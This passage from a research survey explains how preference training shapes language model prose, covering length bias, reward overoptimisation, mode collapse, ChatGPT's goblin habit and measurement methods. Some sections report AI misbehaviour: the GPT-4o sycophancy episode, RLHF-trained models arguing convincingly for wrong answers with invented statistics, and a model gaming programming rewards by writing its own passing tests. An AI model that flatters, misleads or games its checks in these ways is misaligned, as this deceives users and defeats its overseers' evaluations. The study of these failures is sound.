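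The length-only reward matched the learned one almost exactly in the judges' comparisons, although it contained no information about facts or relevance. Even if the judges favoured longer answers, that wouldn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text than training on the length-only reward, but won less often. The length-only reward also did worse on those two sets without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to find more descriptive ways to reach the target length.

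The reward model had already enlarged the preference for length. In the WebGPT pairs, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model also had difficulty learning from most pairs, and its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including many that were wrong.

The researchers tried several changes to PPO. One was to raise β from its usual 0.04 to 0.12, which in the worked example would reduce the feature's share of answers from 37% to 10%. On WebGPT, the higher β cut the average length from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges preferred the new answers to those from standard PPO only 45% of the time. On RLCD, the average length did not fall. Penalising length directly, or leaving long answers out of training, stopped the reward from improving in several runs.

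Changing the reward model's training data helped in some cases, but no single change worked on all three datasets. On Stack Exchange, the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model, and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. The same step left the WebGPT reward model barely more accurate than guessing. Another approach added pairs in which an answer to the right prompt, even a rejected one, beat a good answer to a different prompt. On WebGPT, this cut the average length to 139 tokens with almost no loss in the judges' comparisons.

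Later studies support the finding but suggest that the size of the effect depends on the model. Bharadwaj and colleagues' newer reward models still scored padded answers higher more often than people did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods also exploit length, and that smaller models and those that stay closer to their starting point rely on it more. The figures from Singhal and colleagues' small models may therefore overstate the role of length in much larger assistants. The 2024 paper also found that correcting for length did not stop quality from eventually declining as optimisation continued, and might make the decline worse.

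### When the score rises and quality falls

Training a policy harder against a reward model produces more of whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model is wrong about some answers, further training can also make the policy worse by the standard that the scores should represent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this overoptimisation in an artificial setting because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive.

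"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised language models to score well on the smaller reward models, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

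Two simple formulas fitted the gold score. If s is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, they are:

- Best-of-n: gold score = s × (a − b × s)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = s × (a − b × ln s)

In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks and then falls back to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. In the reinforcement learning formula, this happens at about 7.4 times. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, or about 1.8 when choosing from 16 answers. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula for the gold score using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it holds beyond the data used to fit it.

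Selection alone explains some of this. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of real quality and an unrelated bonus for style, both normally distributed. If style accounts for 20% of the variance in scores, it will also account, on average, for 20% of any gain from selecting high scores. Quality would still rise, but more slowly than the score. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed requires a further error, such as a reward model that becomes less reliable as answers grow more unusual.

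Larger reward models and more preference data delayed or reduced the fall in the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Among policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, those trained with the penalty did not score measurably higher. The researchers warn that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings.

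The same rise and fall appears with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' experiment as its closest empirical precedent, but notes that the experiment found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

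The experiment has limits as evidence about prose. The gold model was itself trained on contractors' rankings, so any style it overvalued counted as quality. Its single score also can't show which features of the writing changed as quality fell.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

Overoptimisation is harder to catch when raters like the results. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could produce wrong answers that people accept. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. In the other, a coding model wrote short programs.

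For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. They then paid 35 people recruited mainly for their reading experience and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers had ten.

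| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. In the story task, the untrained model's arguments sometimes switched from one choice to the other, and training made them more consistent. One argument from the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

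The story results are much weaker than these figures suggest. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

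Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer Llama model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, where Wen and colleagues had found almost no gain. In their repeat of the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but does not fully explain the original result. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not run a new test with human judges. Missing text also affected the programming experiment, though less severely, because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

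Wen and colleagues' findings are best read as evidence about cases where the policy can't produce the right answer and the reward model can't identify it. Sounding convincing is then the easiest way to increase the reward. Contractor ratings may create similar conditions when raters are hurried or don't know the subject.

### How familiar phrasing crowds out alternatives

Most of the preferences discussed so far concern features that only some answers have. A preference for familiar text applies more broadly, because any answer can be worded in more or less familiar ways. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference typicality bias and relates it to psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and trust what they can read easily.

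They model it by adding a term to the reward:

reward = real quality + α × ln P₀(answer)

The weight α measures how much raters favour text that the base model considers probable. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives:

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer)^(1 + α ÷ β) × e^(quality ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Among answers of equal quality, the last term cancels, and the exponent increases the advantage of whatever was already common. If the starting model opens an answer one way 60% of the time and another way 40%, an exponent of 2 changes the split to 69% and 31%, and an exponent of 5 to 88% and 12%. This loss of variety is called mode collapse, after "mode", the statistical term for the most common value.

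Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings, using Nvidia's HelpSteer scores. Paid contractors gave these scores, which makes them more relevant here than labels from another model. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal scores for correctness, the more probable answer tended to score higher for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

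Putting these values straight into the exponent would overstate the effect. The estimate of α is based on probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, which is far more sensitive to small differences. It is safer to convert the estimate into a reward gap first. If one answer's tokens are about 10% more probable on average, an α of 0.57 gives that answer a bonus of about 0.057. With β = 0.05, its odds against an equally good alternative would roughly triple. That is still a large effect from a small preference, but much smaller than the unconverted exponent of 12.4 would imply.

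It is also uncertain how much of the preference is a bias. Two answers with equal scores for correctness may still differ in clarity or completeness. Nvidia's contractors tended to rate coherent answers as more helpful, and a language model usually assigns a higher probability to a coherent answer than to a muddled one. The contractors may therefore have rewarded clarity in some pairs and familiarity in others. To separate the two, researchers would need to match the answers on coherence as well as correctness.

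Even a reasonable preference can make a model's prose monotonous. A rater judges each pair of answers separately and may rightly choose the more familiar opening every time. The resulting labels don't reflect that a regular user will see the same opening in hundreds of answers.

Studies of trained models generally agree that preference training reduces variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) examined each stage of the process and found that models trained with RLHF performed better than SFT models on inputs unlike their training data, but produced less varied output. This looks like a trade-off, since a developer might accept some repetition in exchange for more dependable answers.

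Supervised fine-tuning has less predictable effects. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the model's predictions for each token from variety in its finished answers, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect them differently. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less or more varied than the text it imitates, depending on the model and the data. So a narrow range of phrasing does not by itself prove that raters favoured typical text.

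Some of the lost variety also seems to be recoverable without further training. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompting did, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The probabilities may not matter much, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little difference between this method and simply asking for all the answers at once. On one set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 94.1% of the possible answers with the plain request and 92.2% with the request for probabilities, after up to 1,000 attempts.

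## How a rewarded habit spreads to other uses and later models

Developers sometimes reward a style in one setting and later find it in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for one optional personality, which accounted for only a small share of ChatGPT's answers.

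### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT‑5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

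A few months later, with GPT‑5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common. OpenAI found them concentrated in answers to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personalities. Each personality has its own system prompt, instructions the model receives before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy" mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language.

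Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblins. Dividing each group's share of the goblins by its share of the responses shows how large the difference was:

- Nerdy answers: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7
- All other answers: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.34

On average, Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did. The system prompt could explain some of this difference without any reward, since a model told to be playful will probably write more playful metaphors.

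OpenAI looked for a cause in training by using Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For the same tasks, it compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the datasets were independent, a split that uneven would be unlikely to arise by chance. However, the percentage does not show how much higher the creature answers scored, and those answers may also have been more playful in other ways. *From Lists to Emojis* scored the same answer with the bold type removed, but OpenAI does not report doing this with the creatures. The reward may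 therefore have favoured playfulness in general, with goblins as one of its more common signs.

### Beyond the rewarded prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but it found that use of the two words grew during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

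The two rates can grow in the same proportion and still be far apart. If 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 7,800 other answers mention a goblin, tripling both rates makes them 3 in 100 and 1 in 2,600. For a rare word, the formula for the best policy also predicts roughly proportional growth if the bonus applies to every prompt.

The growth in goblin mentions was much less even in the finished models. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives OpenAI's figures for the change between GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. The habit grew most under personalities with a playful or warm tone. These figures reflect everything OpenAI changed between the two models, so they don't contradict its measurements during training.

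In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on thousands of answers that all mentioned a goblin. When the training examples came with the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen later mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. Llama did so in 60.1% and 50.5%. The other prompts included one for a world-weary noir detective and one that told the model never to talk about goblins unless they were clearly relevant.

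More distinctive personas gave a different result. In another experiment, the researchers trained models under persona prompts, with no system prompt, or in both ways one after the other. The table shows how often the models then mentioned goblins, averaged over three persona prompts:

| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
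| Persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

After persona training alone, the model mentioned goblins almost only when using the persona. In a model that already had the habit, the same training raised goblin mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's default persona, which is how it behaves without special instructions. Before training, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with no prompt. Across four habits and 15 training prompts, habits tended to stay more confined when the training prompt moved the model further from its default. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

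One of their prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When they taught the goblin habit under that sentence alone, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher with that sentence than with other prompts. So a reward for the Nerdy personality might not, by itself, have affected ChatGPT's other answers. But goblin mentions had already become more common with GPT‑5.1, so GPT‑5.4 may have been closer to the case in the table's last row.

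The comparison with ChatGPT is loose, because these small models imitated examples in which every answer had a goblin, while OpenAI's reward only made some answers more probable. Zhao and colleagues also ran one reinforcement learning experiment, on cheating in programming tasks. Qwen could earn full reward by writing its own test and making sure the test passed. After training under a prompt for an expert programmer, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. This supports OpenAI's general point that a rewarded behaviour can spread beyond the condition in which it was rewarded, although cheating isn't a writing style.

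### Answers that become training data

A habit can also reach a later model through its fine-tuning examples. Existing models write some of OpenAI's examples, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's review of a faulty ChatGPT update. If one of those models often mentions goblins, its examples can train the later model to do the same.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which it rewards playful answers, some of which happen to mention a creature, and the model starts mentioning creatures more often. OpenAI then uses some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which makes creature words even more likely. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as part of the habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were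 legitimate.

A habit can compound when each new model is trained on the previous model's answers and then rewarded in the same way. In an invented example, a word appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers, and a reward triples its use. If the developer fine-tunes the next model entirely on these answers, that model starts at about 3 in 10,000 and should stay near that level without a further reward. If the developer applies the same reward again, the rate rises to 9 in 10,000, and a third model trained in the same way would reach 27. A KL penalty wouldn't undo the earlier increases, because it measures change from a starting model that already has the habit.

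This helps explain why GPT‑5.5 used creature words more than GPT‑5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired that personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words then became less common in GPT‑5.4's answers. But OpenAI had started training GPT‑5.5 before finding the cause, so its fine-tuning data already contained creature words. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether it had also used the Nerdy reward on GPT‑5.5. If it had, the reused answers would explain only part of the increase.

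Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT‑5.5 in Codex. OpenAI responded with an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's question clearly calls for it, which The Decoder quotes in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. Such a filter works only for words someone has noticed. OpenAI's training summary for GPT‑6 Astra lists synthetic data from GPT‑5.4 and GPT‑5.5, so less conspicuous habits of those models could have reached Astra.

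Experiments on open models confirm that a model trained on another model's answers picks up their style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of fine-tuning base models from Meta and Google on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' answers apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also trained classifiers on answers from several assistants, then tested them on answers from an assistant they had left out. The classifiers often attributed those answers to ChatGPT. This may mean that many developers have trained on ChatGPT's output, but assistants could also resemble one another because their makers use similar web text and rating criteria.

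A model trained on another model's answers can pick up the preferences of the raters who shaped that other model, even if its own developer never hired a rater. A developer who does hire raters may also find habits in its model that those raters never rewarded.

### Where the Nerdy reward came from

OpenAI does not explain how it built the Nerdy reward. It might have trained a reward model on contractors' choices, or had an AI grader check answers against a description of the personality. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) describes human evaluators ranking playful responses highly, but OpenAI's account does not mention evaluators.

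Human ratings remain a plausible source. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that developers train reward models on millions of human preference judgements, and that the models can pick up unintended biases from them. But this describes reward models in general, and OpenAI says it designed the Nerdy reward for a particular purpose. The goblin case is therefore good evidence of how a rewarded style can spread, but it doesn't show that contractors like mentions of goblins.

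The account also omits figures that readers need to judge the size of the problem. It reports increases and shares, but its text gives no absolute rates. A 175% rise could mean that "goblin" went from appearing in 1 in 100,000 answers to about 3 in 100,000, or from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000. Bogdanovici points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, a personal blog post, that the account also lacks confidence intervals and any estimate of how much the system prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data each contributed. OpenAI could measure those contributions by training otherwise identical models with the reward or the creature examples removed, but it doesn't report having done so.

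### Thumbs, hearts and paid ratings

OpenAI said more about where the reward came from in the GPT‑4o case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's review, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem, but it gives no results from a version without the thumbs reward.

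It is unclear how new this use of thumbs was. In his post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. But in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had presented thumbs as an ordinary part of how it teaches models, and had blamed too much weight on short-term feedback.

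OpenAI's testers noticed a problem in the model's prose before anyone had a measurement for it. Experienced staff talk to each new model before its release, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some thought the model felt slightly off. Automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. The company later called that the wrong decision.

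A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down is reacting to an answer to their own question, without a paid rater's written criteria and usually without a second answer for comparison. They may like the answer because it agrees with them. Paid raters could therefore be less susceptible to flattery, but the GPT‑4o case doesn't establish that, because OpenAI didn't say whether its primary reward came from paid raters. The crowd workers who judged flattering answers for Bharadwaj and colleagues were split about evenly.

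Meta has published a more direct comparison. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one reward model on paid annotators' choices between answers and another to predict which answers would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with different weights on the heart reward, and tested each on at least a million prompts from users:

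| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The researchers found that the models' tone became more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks, while the answers stayed about the same length. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the model responded to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

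Users often add a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned to score farewells higher, and the policy began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Paid annotators who compare two answers at the same point in a conversation would be less likely to create this confound, since both answers are equally close to the end.

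The helpfulness scores suggest that pleasing users can make answers worse by annotators' standards, but they don't show clearly how much worse. They come from the reward model trained on annotators' choices, whose scale has no natural zero, so a 16% fall is hard to interpret. Han and colleagues also found that the heart and helpfulness rewards generally rose together, and they attribute part of the fall to a limited training budget that had to serve both. Users and annotators may therefore agree about most answers, even though training hard for hearts produced a chattier style and lower helpfulness scores.

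## Measuring the change in prose and tracing its cause

OpenAI could trace the goblins in its models' prose through its own training records. Outside researchers have to work from the text models produce, including text from any earlier versions the developer has released. To show that training changed a model's style, they need to compare texts produced under the same conditions except for the training.

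Researchers begin by giving a base model and an instruct model the same prompts, as Juzek and Ward did when they had both models continue the first halves of abstracts. The original second halves are the human baseline, since they share the subject, genre and author of the first halves. If a habit is common in the instruct model's text but not in the base model's or the human's, it probably came from the training that turned the base model into the instruct model.

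People's style also changes from one page to the next, so researchers need to know how much variation is normal. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures the gap between model and human text relative to the differences between two consecutive passages of human text.

Comparisons also need to control for length, because a model that writes twice as much has twice as many chances to use "furthermore". Counting uses per thousand words corrects for most of this, but a single odd text can still distort the result. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) found that a Llama 3 base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one of its texts repeated the name 308 times.

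### Six model families and two scores

*Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, by Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), presents a method that avoids this problem. They sampled 42,000 biomedical abstracts, 4,200 from each year from 2012 to 2021, and cut each one at the sentence boundary nearest its middle. Base and instruct models from six families (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi) then continued the first halves. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

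The researchers took a window of 50 tokens (whole words and punctuation marks) from each continuation and from the scientist's own second half. For each abstract, the window came from the same relative position in all three texts. They recorded only whether each word occurred in the window, so a text that repeated "Deborah" 308 times would add only one to the count for that word. They treated forms such as "delves" and "delving" as one word.

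The first measure, the Lexical Alignment Score, is the share of a model's windows that contain a word minus the share of human windows that do. A word that occurs in 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human ones scores 0.08.

The second, the Triangulated Preference Shift, is meant to pick out what later training added. If H, B and I are the shares for human, base and instruct text, it is:

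score = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

Suppose that a word occurs in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of instruct windows:

- Instruct minus human: 0.10
- Instruct minus base: 0.08
- Base minus human: 0.02
- Score: min(0.10, 0.08) − 0.02 = 0.06

If the base model had already used the word in 18% of windows, the score would be 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06, and the word would not count as a product of later training.

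The score is deliberately strict. In the first example, later training raised the word's share by 8 percentage points. That figure already excludes the 2 points by which the base model's share exceeded people's, but the formula subtracts them again. The score is therefore better for ranking words than for estimating how much training changed each word's share.

The table gives averages over the six families, in percentage points:

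| Word | Instruct minus human | Base minus human | Triangulated Preference Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| these | 16.2 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| suggest | 9.3 | 9.6 | Not in the top 20 |
| furthermore | 7.7 | 2.1 or less | 7.5 |
| additionally | 7.4 | 2.1 or less | 6.5 |
| highlight | 5.9 | 2.1 or less | 5.7 |
| crucial | 5.3 | 2.1 or less | 5.2 |

The base models overused "suggest" as much as the assistants did, while nearly all the overuse of "furthermore" appeared after the base stage. Comparing only assistants with people would make both words look like habits learned in later training.

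Juzek and colleagues also combined the words' first scores into one figure for each model's text. Human text scores 0.0304 on this measure, because it contains many of the common words that models use at a different rate. These are the results for a further 8,400 abstracts, which closely match those for the original sample:

| Family | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.0346 | 0.0306 |
| Gemma | 0.0332 | 0.0326 |
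| Llama | 0.0331 | 0.0338 |
| Mistral | 0.0333 | 0.0320 |
| OLMo | 0.0345 | 0.0317 |
| Yi | 0.0329 | 0.0304 |

The instruct model was closer to people than the base model in all but one of the six families, Llama. But when the researchers counted only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), this advantage reversed in four families and weakened in the other two. Later training seems to have corrected some of the base models' habits, such as using "that" and "be" too often, while adding a distinctive vocabulary.

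The method finds words that earlier researchers picked out by hand, including all 32 on one list and 240 of the 291 on another. It is much less sensitive to rare words. Even at the rate that Juzek and Ward found in Llama's instruct model, "nuanced" would occur in about 0.26% of 50-word windows, so it would score at most 0.0026, while the twentieth word on the new list scores 0.059. Readers may well notice "nuanced" more than an extra "these", despite its lower score.

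Two choices in the set-up could exaggerate the differences between models. The researchers had every model pick the most probable token at each step, which makes the results repeatable but can make a model use a word constantly when it is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. They also gave the instruct models a chat instruction to reply only with the continuation, while the base models received the bare text, so part of the gap may come from the prompt format. The base models may also have seen some of these abstracts in pretraining, which would make their text look more human.

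The Preference Shift score, like Juzek and Ward's earlier comparison of Llama models, can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning, so the data don't fully support its name. The word "furthermore," for example, could have come from raters' choices or from the example answers used in fine-tuning.

### Grammar as well as vocabulary

In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Reinhart and colleagues examined grammar as well as vocabulary. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, blogs, speech and film scripts. They gave the first passage to six models and asked each to write 500 more words in the same style. They dropped any text for which a model refused or gave an unusable answer, which left 8,290.

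They then counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. One is the present participial clause, as in "the crumb firms up, losing water to the crust". Another is nominalisation, which turns a verb or adjective into a noun, so that starch "undergoes recrystallisation" when it could simply recrystallise. GPT-4o used these features far more often than people did:

| Feature | GPT-4o's rate, relative to people |
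|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 5.3 times |
| "That" clauses as subjects | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisations | 2.1 times |
| Phrases joined by "and" or "or" | 1.9 times |
| Passives that name no agent | About half |

The Llama 3 instruct models shared the preference for the first four, while the Llama 3 base models used most features at rates close to people's. The 70-billion-parameter models had much the same style as the 8-billion-parameter ones. A simple classifier that used these features could tell base-model text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the instruct models and GPT-4o, its accuracy was mostly above 90%.

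How noticeable a word is depends on genre as much as frequency. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts and "amidst" in 27%, across a collection that included news and academic prose. Either word is unremarkable in a short story but would stand out in a journal article.

These results seem to conflict with those of Juzek and colleagues, whose instruct models were mostly closer to people overall, but the two studies measured different things. Juzek and colleagues' windowed score gives most weight to very common words in a single genre, while this study used Biber's features, which describe how sentences are built, on texts from several genres. The studies agree better on content words, where the instruct models did worse. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which covers English and Czech, also reports that base models generally match human style better than instruct models do.

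Reinhart and colleagues attribute the change to instruction tuning, their name for everything that turns a base model into an assistant. They suggest that GPT-4o and Llama may differ because raters had different preferences or because the developers trained on different tasks. Neither company documents this training publicly, so the researchers conclude that they can't determine the cause more precisely.

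### Separating the stages

Some developers of open models release checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage of training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), for example, uses four from OLMo 2 7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training with DPO, and the final version. The final version has also been through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems such as those in mathematics. Comparing the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint shows what preference training added.

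In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert asked two checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B, an open model built on Llama 3.1, what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote four plain paragraphs of about 290 words in total. After DPO, it wrote about 550 words with similar information, arranged in three lists with 13 items, each beginning with a bold label. The answer nearly doubled in length even though the developers had used a version of DPO that controls for length.

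The layout changed between those two checkpoints, but some of the wording that people associate with assistants appeared before the model had trained on any preference pairs. The earlier answer describes agents guided "not by handcrafted reward functions but by the nuanced understanding" of human trainers, which includes both the word "nuanced" and the "not X but Y" construction. The later answer contains neither. One answer from each checkpoint can't establish a trend, but it shows why researchers shouldn't assume that preference training introduced every familiar habit.

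Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, made the comparison with fiction on a much larger scale. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a public website, and cut each one at four points between 40% and 90% of the way through. Four checkpoints of OLMo 32B wrote five continuations from each point, and the researchers compared these with the original endings.

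They measured style with a neural network designed to respond to how a text is written and to ignore its subject. The table gives results for the *New Yorker* stories. The last column shows how much the size of the jumps in subject from one sentence to the next varies within a story:

| Text | Distance from human style | Variety of style between stories (human = 1) | Unevenness of topic jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
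| Human | – | 1.00 | 0.105 |
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 | 0.096 |
| After SFT | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.089 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| After RLVR | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.081 |

The distance from human style rose by 0.28 between the base model and the DPO checkpoint. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 0.16 of that, or 57%, and DPO for the other 43%. RLVR changed almost nothing. Length does not seem to explain the fall in variety, which remained when the researchers compared the same number of sentences from each text.

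DPO accounts for more of the change on a different measure. Li and colleagues compared the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote from the same opening. Variety was 83% of the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and about 40% after DPO and RLVR. It seems that supervised fine-tuning set the model's general style, and that DPO then made its continuations of the same opening more alike.

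The base model received only the story's opening, while the later checkpoints received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. As the researchers point out, the first step in the table therefore combines the effects of fine-tuning and the new prompt. The prompt format stayed the same from SFT to DPO, so that step gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of training.

The base model also differed from human fiction. About 47% of its sentences contained conflict, compared with 20% in the human endings and only 7.5% for the final model. Later training corrected the excess but reduced conflict to below the human level.

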